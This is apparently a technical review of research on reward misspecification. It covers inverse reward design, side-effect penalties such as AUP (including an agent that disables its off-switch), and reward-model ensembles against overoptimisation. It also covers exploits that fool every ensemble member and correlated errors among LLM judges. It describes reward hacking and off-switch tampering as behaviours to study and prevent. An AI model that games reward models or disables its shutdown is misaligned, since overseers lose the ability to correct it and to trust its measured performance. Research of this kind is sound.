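The training environment has no lava. A direct route takes 4 steps and crosses 2 squares of grass, while a detour takes 6 steps and avoids the grass. The designer writes a reward with −2 for grass and 0 for lava, so the robot takes the detour.

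If the true grass weight is −2, the detour is worth −6 and the direct route −8. With β = 1, the designer is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to write a reward that produces the detour as one that produces the direct route. If the true grass weight is 0, the detour is worth −6 and the direct route −4, and the odds are reversed. The posterior therefore assigns 88% probability to a grass weight of −2. Each lava weight still has probability one third, because the lava weight made no difference to anything the robot did in training.

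The robot now has to choose between a 4-step route that crosses one square of lava and an 8-step route around it. Neither route has any grass.

| True lava weight | Across the lava | Around the lava |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |

A robot that follows the written reward crosses the lava. A robot that maximises the average reward over the posterior also crosses it, because the possible errors cancel out, as in Armstrong's nail factory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample candidate rewards from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst-case score. The worst case is −14 for crossing the lava and −8 for going around, so the robot goes around.

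### What to measure rewards against

Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that the choice made by worst-case planning can depend on where each candidate's zero point lies. Averaging doesn't have this weakness. Suppose we measure both routes in the table relative to the route across the lava, which then scores zero under every candidate. The route around scores +6, −4 or −14, so its worst case is −14 and the cautious robot now crosses the lava. Minimax regret doesn't depend on the zero point, but it would also choose the lava here, because crossing scores at most 6 points less than going around, while going around can score 14 points less than crossing.

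Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the best was the average behaviour that the written reward produced in training. They think this worked because the test environments were similar to the training ones, so the robot could usually find a route like those it took in training.

Taking the worst case separately for each step avoided lava much more reliably than taking it once for the whole route. The robot has only a limited sample of candidate objectives. If one candidate penalises lava and another penalises ice, a step-by-step minimum avoids both. A minimum over the whole route might need a single candidate that penalises both to do the same.

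### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world with four types of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The true objective is to reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, and the researchers recorded how often a robot's route touched the lava.

In the side-effect condition, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer had never considered what weight to give it. This is the same problem as in the worked example.

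The reward-hacking condition used two sensors that gave the same reading for every square in training. In the test, the first sensor classified lava as the target and the second classified it as grass. The written reward used the first sensor, so a robot that followed it literally might head for the lava. But a reward based on the second sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the posterior included it too. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors classified correctly. If both sensors had classified lava as the target, the two rewards would not have differed on it.

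A harder version removed the terrain labels. The robot instead received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain type, and none of the numbers stood for lava. The designer's reward came from a linear model fitted to 1,000 examples of the three familiar types: grass, dirt and targets. Lava produced unfamiliar combinations of numbers, and candidate objectives that agreed on the familiar types could give them very different scores.

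Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported the rates only in a bar chart. In the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, robots using inverse reward design touched lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. The chart's scale for these conditions goes up to 40%, so even the literal robots avoided lava in most runs. The results were similar when the robots worked directly from the 50 numbers.

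All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target. The classifier could label a lava square as a target, and the robot then reasoned from that label instead of the square's unusual numbers. Early processing can therefore hide the evidence that would have made the candidate objectives disagree.

Counting contacts with lava also measures only the harm that caution prevents, not the reward it gives up. Everything unfamiliar in Lavaland was bad, so avoiding unfamiliar squares was always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

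### Separate rewards for separate environments

A single written reward may leave many weights undetermined, but rewards written for different environments can each determine some of them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write one reward per environment instead of a single reward for all of them. The robot multiplies the likelihoods of all the written rewards to get one posterior, then plans with the posterior mean.

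"Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer" compares writing a single reward for all training environments with writing a separate reward for each and inferring a common reward from them. The experiments involved 30 people in a grid world and 60 people programming a simulated robot arm to move around a person and a vase. Participants adjusted the reward weights with sliders. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

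Part of the benefit could have come from treating the rewards as evidence rather than from writing them separately, so Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single rewards. This reduced the regret from the single rewards, but the separate rewards still did better.

In further grid-world studies with more varied environments, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. Separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With only two types, the task was easy either way, and with all five, participants had to consider every trade-off at once.

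The studies also showed that environments are most informative when only a few rewards produce the right route. People take longer to find one of these rewards, but the reward they find is more likely to work elsewhere. An environment where almost any reward works is easy for the designer but rules out few candidates.

Participants saw the route they were supposed to produce, whereas real designers have to decide what good behaviour looks like. The calculation also assumes that mistakes in different environments are independent. If a designer forgets the same thing in every environment, multiplying the likelihoods makes the robot more confident without correcting the mistake.

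### Asking where the candidates disagree

The robot can also choose its own questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is training an assistant to book flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight available, a $7 nonstop daytime one. Because the assistant never wrongly picked an overnight flight, she never mentions them, and it later books a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

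The assistant can't tell from Alice's favourite flight how she would rank the others, so it offers her two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One would select a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but she prefers the second reward, so the assistant learns that she would pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

To choose a question, the assistant calculates each question's expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true objective. If two equally likely candidates predict opposite answers with certainty, the assistant gains one bit by asking. If Alice would answer at random under both, the assistant is just as unsure of her answer but would learn nothing about her objective from it. The assistant therefore looks for questions on which the candidates disagree,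 and ignores those that Alice would find hard to answer.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flights and in a grid world, with 20 features in each. After as few as five questions, asking Alice to choose from a small set of rewards gave lower regret than asking her to choose from all 10,000, even when the questions were random. The full set was better for the first question because her choice quickly identified the best behaviour in training. After that, only choices from smaller sets could reveal her preferences among the alternatives. Selecting questions by information gain reduced regret further.

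A computer simulated all the answers using the same model of human error that the assistant assumed, which probably made learning easier. All the questions concerned behaviour in one training environment, so if it contained no lava, they could not reveal the weight on lava.

### New environments and excessive caution

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addressed this problem by having the robot ask questions about environments it meets after training. The robot collects these environments in batches and asks the same question separately for each environment in a batch. It plans cautiously while it is still learning.

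In 12-by-12 grid worlds, this method identified the true reward exactly after 10 to 30 updates, depending on the size and number of batches. Each update used one answer about one environment. When all the questions were about a single environment, the robot came close to the best behaviour after about 50 updates but never identified the reward completely. When new features appeared over time, the batch method needed about 40 updates. However, the robot never had to discover that a new kind of feature existed, because it already had a weight for each of these features, which were set to zero in earlier environments.

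Liampas also tried to save human effort by collecting one answer for a whole batch. The posterior then did not converge on any reward, because the best reward in one environment could be the worst in another.

Caution made the robot's results more predictable, but the robot earned much less reward while it was still unsure. With strong penalties for uncertainty, it stayed near its starting point instead of heading for the goal, a problem known as blindness to success. A milder rule, which subtracted the variance of the candidates' scores from their average, did better than taking the worst case. The loss of reward disappeared only once the robot was almost certain of the reward, and by then a robot that ignored uncertainty also behaved optimally.

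### What the robot must know in advance

All these methods need a candidate set that contains the true objective or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that inverse reward design would probably fail in Lavaland if the robot saw each type of terrain as a mixture of red, green and blue. The method's candidates were weighted sums of features, and no weighted sum of three colours is likely to describe what the designer wants.

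Mindermann and colleagues measured the effect of using too narrow a set of candidate objectives. They gave the simulated person a reward that depended on combinations of features, which the assistant could learn well if its candidates included such combinations. If it considered only weighted sums of single features, it became confident but still had high regret in new environments. It had eliminated most of its candidates, and those that remained disagreed too little to reveal the problem.

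To evaluate a written reward, the robot must also be able to plan, because it has to work out what behaviour many other rewards would have produced. This is feasible on a small grid but much harder in a realistic environment. Mindermann and colleagues reduced the computation by calculating the behaviour for a limited pool of rewards in advance.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other objectives

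*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a set of rewards that doesn't need to contain the true objective. Its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), is meant for designers who expect to correct a reward later. Until then, the robot should avoid actions that would make the correct objective harder to achieve.

The robot has one main reward and a set of auxiliary rewards. For each auxiliary reward, it estimates how many points it could earn in future if it took an action, and how many if it did nothing for that turn. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences:

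AUP reward = main reward − λ × (penalty / total auxiliary value after doing nothing)

Suppose that after doing nothing, the robot could earn 10 points on one auxiliary reward and 6 on another. If pushing a crate into a corner would lower these to 7 and 5, the penalty is 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing by 16 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a deduction of about 0.17. Increases count too, because avoiding shutdown would make the robot better able to earn every auxiliary reward and would otherwise go unpenalized.

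Turner and colleagues generated these auxiliary rewards at random, giving each state a value between 0 and 1. The rewards are not candidates for the designer's goal, and the robot never tries to score well on them. Whether they agree about an outcome is no evidence of its quality. They help because many different goals depend on the same things. For example, a broken machine can't make any of the products it used to make. A robot that protects its ability to pursue random goals will therefore often protect its ability to pursue the correct one too.

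The tests used five small grid worlds, where the robot could trap a crate, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet that was already moving. The standard set had 30 random rewards, but as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve others.

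The strength of the penalty, λ, matters more than the content of the auxiliary rewards. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. A robot that earned 1 point for the goal therefore received 1 − λ after the penalty. If λ was above 1, the robot never finished its task.

The simplest version also failed the off-switch test. The robot had two turns to disable the switch, so it could do nothing on the first and still disable it on the second. With an auxiliary reward of 1 point for every turn the robot stays on and a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately would be worth 250 points and waiting one turn would be worth 249. The penalty for disabling it immediately is the difference, 1 point, even though the robot would lose about 250 points by being shut down. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing the results several turns ahead, which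 requires a model of the environment.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) developed a related method that rewards a robot for keeping possible future tasks achievable. This reward could also encourage the robot to stop people from doing anything irreversible, so the researchers exclude tasks that would have become impossible even if the robot had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. They prove that, in deterministic environments, this exclusion removes the incentive to interfere.

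AUP has also worked in SafeLife, a larger simulated world. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) replaces the random set with a single auxiliary reward. According to *Be Considerate* (2021), the robot learns this reward without human labels, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses its observations. This one reward was enough to discourage side effects, so the protection in SafeLife did not come from comparing several objectives.

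## Experiments with ensembles of learned reward models

Researchers can't write down the true objective for a language model as they can for a grid world, so they rely on gold evaluators instead. Between 2022 and 2024, several teams used them to test whether an ensemble of learned reward models is harder to exploit than a single one. It usually was, but some ways of getting an undeserved high score worked on every model in the ensemble. Later researchers have made ensembles more efficient and more varied, but they have not shown that this removes the shared errors.

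### How the gold score rises and falls

Most of these experiments follow the design that Gao and colleagues used to measure overoptimisation. Their gold evaluator was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels.

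If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy has a gold score of zero, these formulas describe how the score changes during optimisation:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α controls how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β controls how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats and takes about 1,400 samples. By 25 nats, the gain is back to zero. Halving β would double the height of the peak and move it from 6.25 to 25 nats.

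Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000 before running that experiment. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

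They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart's law, in which optimisation produces outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. An ensemble could help here if its models disagree on how to score these unfamiliar outputs.

Another remedy is to retrain the proxy on fresh labels during optimisation. If α is 1 and β is 0.5 in reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at about 7.4 nats. If developers replaced the proxy halfway with one trained on new outputs, the formula would predict a score of 2.30 at the same total distance, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the two distances add up.

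Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on preference comparisons without first fitting a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The evidence for that exact formula is not strong, because a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

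### Three aggregation rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, adapted this design to ensembles. They compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k that k reward models give to one answer:

- mean = (R₁ + … + R_k)/k
- minimum = the lowest of R₁ to R_k
- penalised mean = mean − λ × variance of the scores

The number λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. In this invented example, λ is 0.5 and one of five models greatly overrates answer Y.

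| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Y | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |

The mean selects Y because a single large error can outweigh four low scores. The other two rules select X. The minimum is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, but it discards a good answer if one model underrates it.

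In the penalised mean, the relative weight of the penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ that works for one ensemble may be much too strong or too weak for another. Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtract the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues also dealt with a problem that affects the minimum and the median. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the offset of its scores for that prompt is arbitrary. If one model scores every answer 5 points lower than the others do, the minimum is just that model's score. To prevent this, they added a small training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, which puts the models' scores on a common level.

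### Five models with different fine-tuning seeds

Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models. The models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same data with the same settings. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

The gold evaluator had 7 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used proxies with 44 million. Coste and colleagues labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts with the gold evaluator, then made a second dataset with 25% of the labels flipped. Human annotators commonly disagree with each other at about that rate.

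They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, or about 8.4 nats by the standard formula. At the end of this search, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with the flipped labels. These differences include any drop in the single models' scores since their peak. The gold score never fell with the minimum or the penalised mean. With the plain mean, it fell only when the labels had been flipped.

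Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, for which Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the language model in small steps. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it without a KL penalty. With the rules, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to stop the gold score from falling, with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

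Adding a fourth model to an ensemble of three clearly helped, but adding a fifth usually made little difference. Ensembles also helped when the proxies were larger or had more training data. Even when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the language model they were scoring, the cautious rules beat a single proxy.

### Different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that models with the same pretraining would be too similar. They pretrained five versions of T5, a language model from Google, at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned every version five times, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. They used these to compare two kinds of five-model ensembles. The models in a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretraining seed, while those in a pretraining ensemble each have a different one.

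The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay faithful to the article. The reward models for the Reddit and assistant tasks learned from human preference labels. For the news task, they learned from pairs of texts labelled for whether one supports the other.

On the Reddit task, reward models with 3 billion parameters selected the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared the selected summary with one from the starting policy. The win rate was 85.3% with a single model, 87.3% with the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble, and 90.0% with the mean of a pretraining ensemble. The aggregation rule made less difference. For the pretraining ensemble, the win rate was 89.5% with the mean minus one standard deviation, 88.9% with the median, and 88.3% with the minimum.

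With the smallest reward models, the cautious rule of taking the minimum scored slightly higher than taking the mean (72.7% versus 72.1%). Those models probably made larger individual errors, so a cautious rule had more to correct.

In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength of KL penalty. The penalty weakens from left to right in this table, letting the policy move further from the reference policy. A fall in the gold score in that direction is overoptimisation. The scores are for the Reddit task, and both ensembles use the mean of their members' rewards.

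| Size of each reward model | Reward used in training | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | Single model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220 million | Fine-tuning ensemble | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220 million | Pretraining ensemble | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | Single model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million | Fine-tuning ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
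| 770 million | Pretraining ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

Only the pretraining ensemble kept improving under the weakest penalty at the larger of these sizes. At the smaller size, all three got worse, though the pretraining ensemble declined the least. A single model with 770 million parameters did far better than any ensemble of five models with 220 million each, so developers with a fixed budget may gain more from one larger reward model.

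Ensembles helped little on the news task. Eisenstein and colleagues think this is because very short summaries are an easy way to avoid factual errors, and all the reward models gave them high scores.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

These experiments mainly tested mitigation, but they also produced evidence about detection. In the next table, one model with 3 billion parameters selects the summary it scores highest from n summaries on the Reddit task, and other models score the same summary. The last two columns show how often another model would have picked that summary too.

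| n | Score from the selecting model | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining | Same choice, same pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 74% | 62% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 43% | 26% |

The gap between the selecting model's scores and the other models' scores grows with n, as expected if the search is exploiting the selecting model's individual errors. At n = 64, the overstatement is 0.53 points when measured against models with different pretraining, but only 0.25 when measured against models with the same pretraining. A developer who monitored training with a fine-tuning ensemble would therefore miss at least half of the overstatement.

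Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between models with different pretraining. A developer can calculate this agreement without a gold evaluator.

Coste and colleagues tracked the variance of the five scores during PPO. When they optimised the mean, the variance nearly tripled with clean labels and rose to about 2.5 times its starting value with noisy ones. In Afrin and Shihab's model with normally distributed errors, optimising the mean leaves expected disagreement unchanged, so the rise in variance suggests that the individual errors of real reward models grow as the policy moves towards unfamiliar outputs.

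With the penalised mean and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%. Coste and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the penalty prevents exploitation, and the higher gold scores support that interpretation. But the penalty rewards the policy for keeping the variance low, so a developer who uses it can no longer treat low variance as independent evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the reward models. Keeping a few models out of the training reward would preserve a separate check.

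Disagreement is much less informative about individual outputs. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether it could help choose which comparisons people should label. They trained ensembles to judge summaries, starting all the models in an ensemble from the same pretrained language model and training each on a different random half of the data. The system repeatedly drew 16 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 and requested the label for the one on which the models disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

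Gleave and Irving then examined why. Some comparisons are difficult because people disagree about them, and labelling more of these teaches a model little. To measure only the errors that more data could correct, they trained a reward model on the full human dataset, treated its predicted probabilities as correct, and used it to label data for new ensembles. They could then compare the disagreement within each ensemble with its actual error on every example.

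The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three models and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving attribute this weak correlation to the pretrained model that the reward models share. In simulated robotics and Atari games, where researchers train reward models from scratch, a similar method had reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of tasks.

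These results are compatible with the rise in disagreement during training, because a signal that is weak on each output can still show a clear trend when averaged over thousands of outputs. Disagreement is therefore probably more useful for deciding whether a training run needs investigation than for identifying its bad answers. Gleave and Irving used ordinary summaries rather than ones that a policy had learned to produce, so their correlation may not hold under strong optimisation.

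### Exploits that worked on every model

Eisenstein and colleagues also read outputs from the trained policies and looked for sudden changes in style. They found five that the ensembles failed to prevent.

- In the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training on the ensemble's mean score, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists.
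- In the Reddit task, summaries became about twice as long, and the longest stretch they shared with the original post also doubled.
- In the news task, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

Policies trained on individual models from the ensemble changed in the same ways. For lists, three of the five individual models produced an increase as large as the ensemble's.

The data partly explain the long summaries, because people had slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more. Training greatly exaggerated both preferences. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the data do not explain them in the same way.

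Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose five reward models learn from summaries of similar length, and each picks up a slight preference for longer ones, worth 0.8 to 1.2 points per 100 characters. A summary 400 characters longer than usual then gains 3.2 to 4.8 points. The scores spread out, but all five models still rank the long summary first, so a developer who monitored how similarly they rank outputs would see perfect agreement. Taking the minimum doesn't help, because even the lowest score has risen by 3.2 points.

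Ensembles are better at showing uncertainty about close decisions than about cases far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy away from close decisions and towards cases where all the models may be confidently wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues expect other uncertainty estimates to have the same weakness unless they account for an output's distance from the training data.

### Why the two verdicts differ

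Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n and, with a small KL penalty, prevent it in PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. The source of diversity does not explain why their conclusions differ, because Coste and colleagues reached the more favourable one with the less diverse kind of ensemble.

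The labels are a more likely reason. Coste and colleagues took their labels from the gold evaluator and added random errors. Random errors don't favour any kind of answer, so there is no consistent mistake for all five models to learn. Human labels can contain consistent mistakes, such as a preference for length. Using the gold evaluator for both labelling and judging also hides its own errors. If it overrates lists, the proxies will learn to overrate them too, and the rising gold score will look like success.

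Eisenstein and colleagues had a related problem, because their larger reward model was trained on the same human labels as the ensembles. They therefore repeated some tests with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those labels, as the evaluator. Ensembles still beat single models under PaLM 2's ratings, but there were also more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse. Evidently, a gold evaluator trained on the same data as the proxies can make an ensemble look safer than it is.

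Coste and colleagues counted an ensemble as successful if its gold score didn't fall, while Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific exploits in the text. A policy can improve on average and still write far too many lists, so both conclusions could be true of the same policy. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence, for 20,000 steps, compared with 3,000 in most of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs. Step counts aren't directly comparable between the two setups, but longer training gives a policy more chances to find outputs that all the models overrate.

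### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to run as one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) reduced this computation by averaging the models' weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. If φ₁ to φ_M are the weights of M reward models, the combined model has weights (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M. It is the same size as a single model, so it takes no longer to run.

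Averaging the reward models' weights works because all the models start from the same pretrained network and fine-tuning doesn't move them far apart. Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks would normally produce nonsense. Ramé and colleagues made the models differ by changing the learning rate, other training settings and the order of the data, and by starting some from different points in an earlier stage of fine-tuning.

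On summarisation, a policy trained with a weight-averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by an evaluator used as an oracle. Averaging weights was also more robust to wrong labels than averaging scores. Each model memorises wrong labels differently, and averaging the weights tends to keep only what the models have in common.

That property doesn't help with errors that the models share. In Ramé and colleagues' experiments, the equivalent of the gold score still rose and then collapsed, though averaging more models, up to ten, raised the peak and delayed the collapse. The method also can't combine models with different pretraining, and those models gave Eisenstein and colleagues their largest gains.

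Another drawback of weight averaging is that the combined model gives only one score for each output, so there is no disagreement to monitor for signs of divergence. Developers could keep the original models and run them on occasional samples, which would take some extra compute.

### Merged experts and other cheap ensembles

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create variety within one model by copying some of a language model's layers eight times to make eight "experts". One expert is always active, and a small router selects which of the others to use for each piece of text. After training this network as a reward model, they merge the experts into a single set of layers by taking a weighted average, in which the always-active expert usually gets 75% of the weight.

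They compared the merged model with a four-model ensemble, using a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The merged model took about half as long to train as the ensemble and scored a batch of answers in about 0.38 seconds, compared with 1.54 seconds. In PPO, versions trained with four or six routed experts at a time generally reached higher gold scores than the mean, the minimum, the penalised mean or weight averaging.

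The advantage may be smaller than it looks. The weight-averaged model combined only three reward models, although Ramé and colleagues had found that combining more worked better. All the reward models were also weak. The best merged model was right 58% to 61% of the time on three sets of human preferences, where guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4.1 nano preferred the final answers from the best merged model's policy in 22% of cases and those from the mean ensemble's policy in 18%, and judged the rest to be ties.

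The merged model's gold score also fell after its peak, although it stayed well above a single model's. Fu and Xue's gold evaluator learned from the same preference data as the proxies, the arrangement that made ensembles look safer in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. Fu and Xue did not check for particular exploits such as lists or long answers, so their results don't show whether merging removes exploits the models share.

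Other methods try to estimate uncertainty without training several complete models. Some give one network several output layers and use the lowest of their scores. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a single model to estimate both the reward and its own uncertainty. Sharing most of the network reduces computation, but Gleave and Irving's results suggest that it could also make the uncertainty estimates less reliable.

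### Evaluators from different model families

If models with different pretraining seeds are still too similar, developers could use models from different companies. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried this on school maths problems. Four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, each estimated the probability that a solution was acceptable. The reward was the average logarithm of these probabilities.

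The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, and at first the solutions became more accurate. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The correct answers to these problems are known, so this result doesn't depend on the quality of a gold evaluator.

The experiment could have tested a stronger ensemble, however. The reward was a plain average, the rule that had failed with noisy labels in Coste and colleagues' experiments, and one of the four evaluators was also the model being trained. A more cautious rule with four independent evaluators might have worked for longer. Still, the result supports Afrin and Shihab's point that using different models does not guarantee different errors once a system optimises against them.

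### Errors that come from the labels

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close to the gold reward on the starting model's outputs, most of the improvement from optimising the proxy carries over to the gold reward. Averaging several reward models can therefore help by cancelling their individual errors, which brings the proxy closer to the gold reward, but it does not remove the errors they share.

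In Aouad and colleagues' simplified model, the number of labeled comparisons also sets a maximum gain, no matter how developers use them. Training five reward models on the same comparisons may get closer to that maximum than training one, but can't exceed it.

More labels don't help if raters make a consistent mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that when raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model learns this preference even with unlimited data and enough capacity to fit the labels perfectly. Every model that fits the labels well will therefore have the same preference. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that weight averaging and other methods for making reward models more robust could not fully remove a bias learned from the preference data without making the answers worse.

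Developers can look for a suspected bias directly instead of waiting for the models to disagree. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds a reward from named features, one of which is sycophancy, and fits a weight for each feature to preference labels written by a language model. With labels from Google's Gemma, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the written principles given to Gemma discouraged it. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty, which made the ratings depend much less on whether users said they liked a text. The method works only for biases that someone has thought to name, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias may redirect the optimisation towards others.

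The same fit gave a weight near zero with labels from Qwen and a negative weight with labels from GPT-OSS. This suggests that reward models trained on labels from different sources could disagree about sycophancy, even though models trained on one set of labels would not. But different sources can have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five existing reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer, and all five favoured agreeing with the user more than 24% of the time.

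## How often separately built evaluators make the same mistakes

A candidate set can reveal a problem only if its members make different mistakes, and using models from different companies does not guarantee this. Several researchers have measured how much the errors of existing language models overlap by comparing the models' answers with known answers or human labels. They didn't train any policy against the models, so their results describe evaluators before optimisation pressure is applied.

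### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement doesn't measure how often they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using answers from two public leaderboards.

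| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because two models with nothing in common will often both choose a wrong option that is especially plausible. Whatever the cause, a developer who relies on disagreement to detect errors will miss these, because the models give the same wrong answer.

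The overlap can be even larger on specialised material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the majority vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

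### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had answered the same question, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer.

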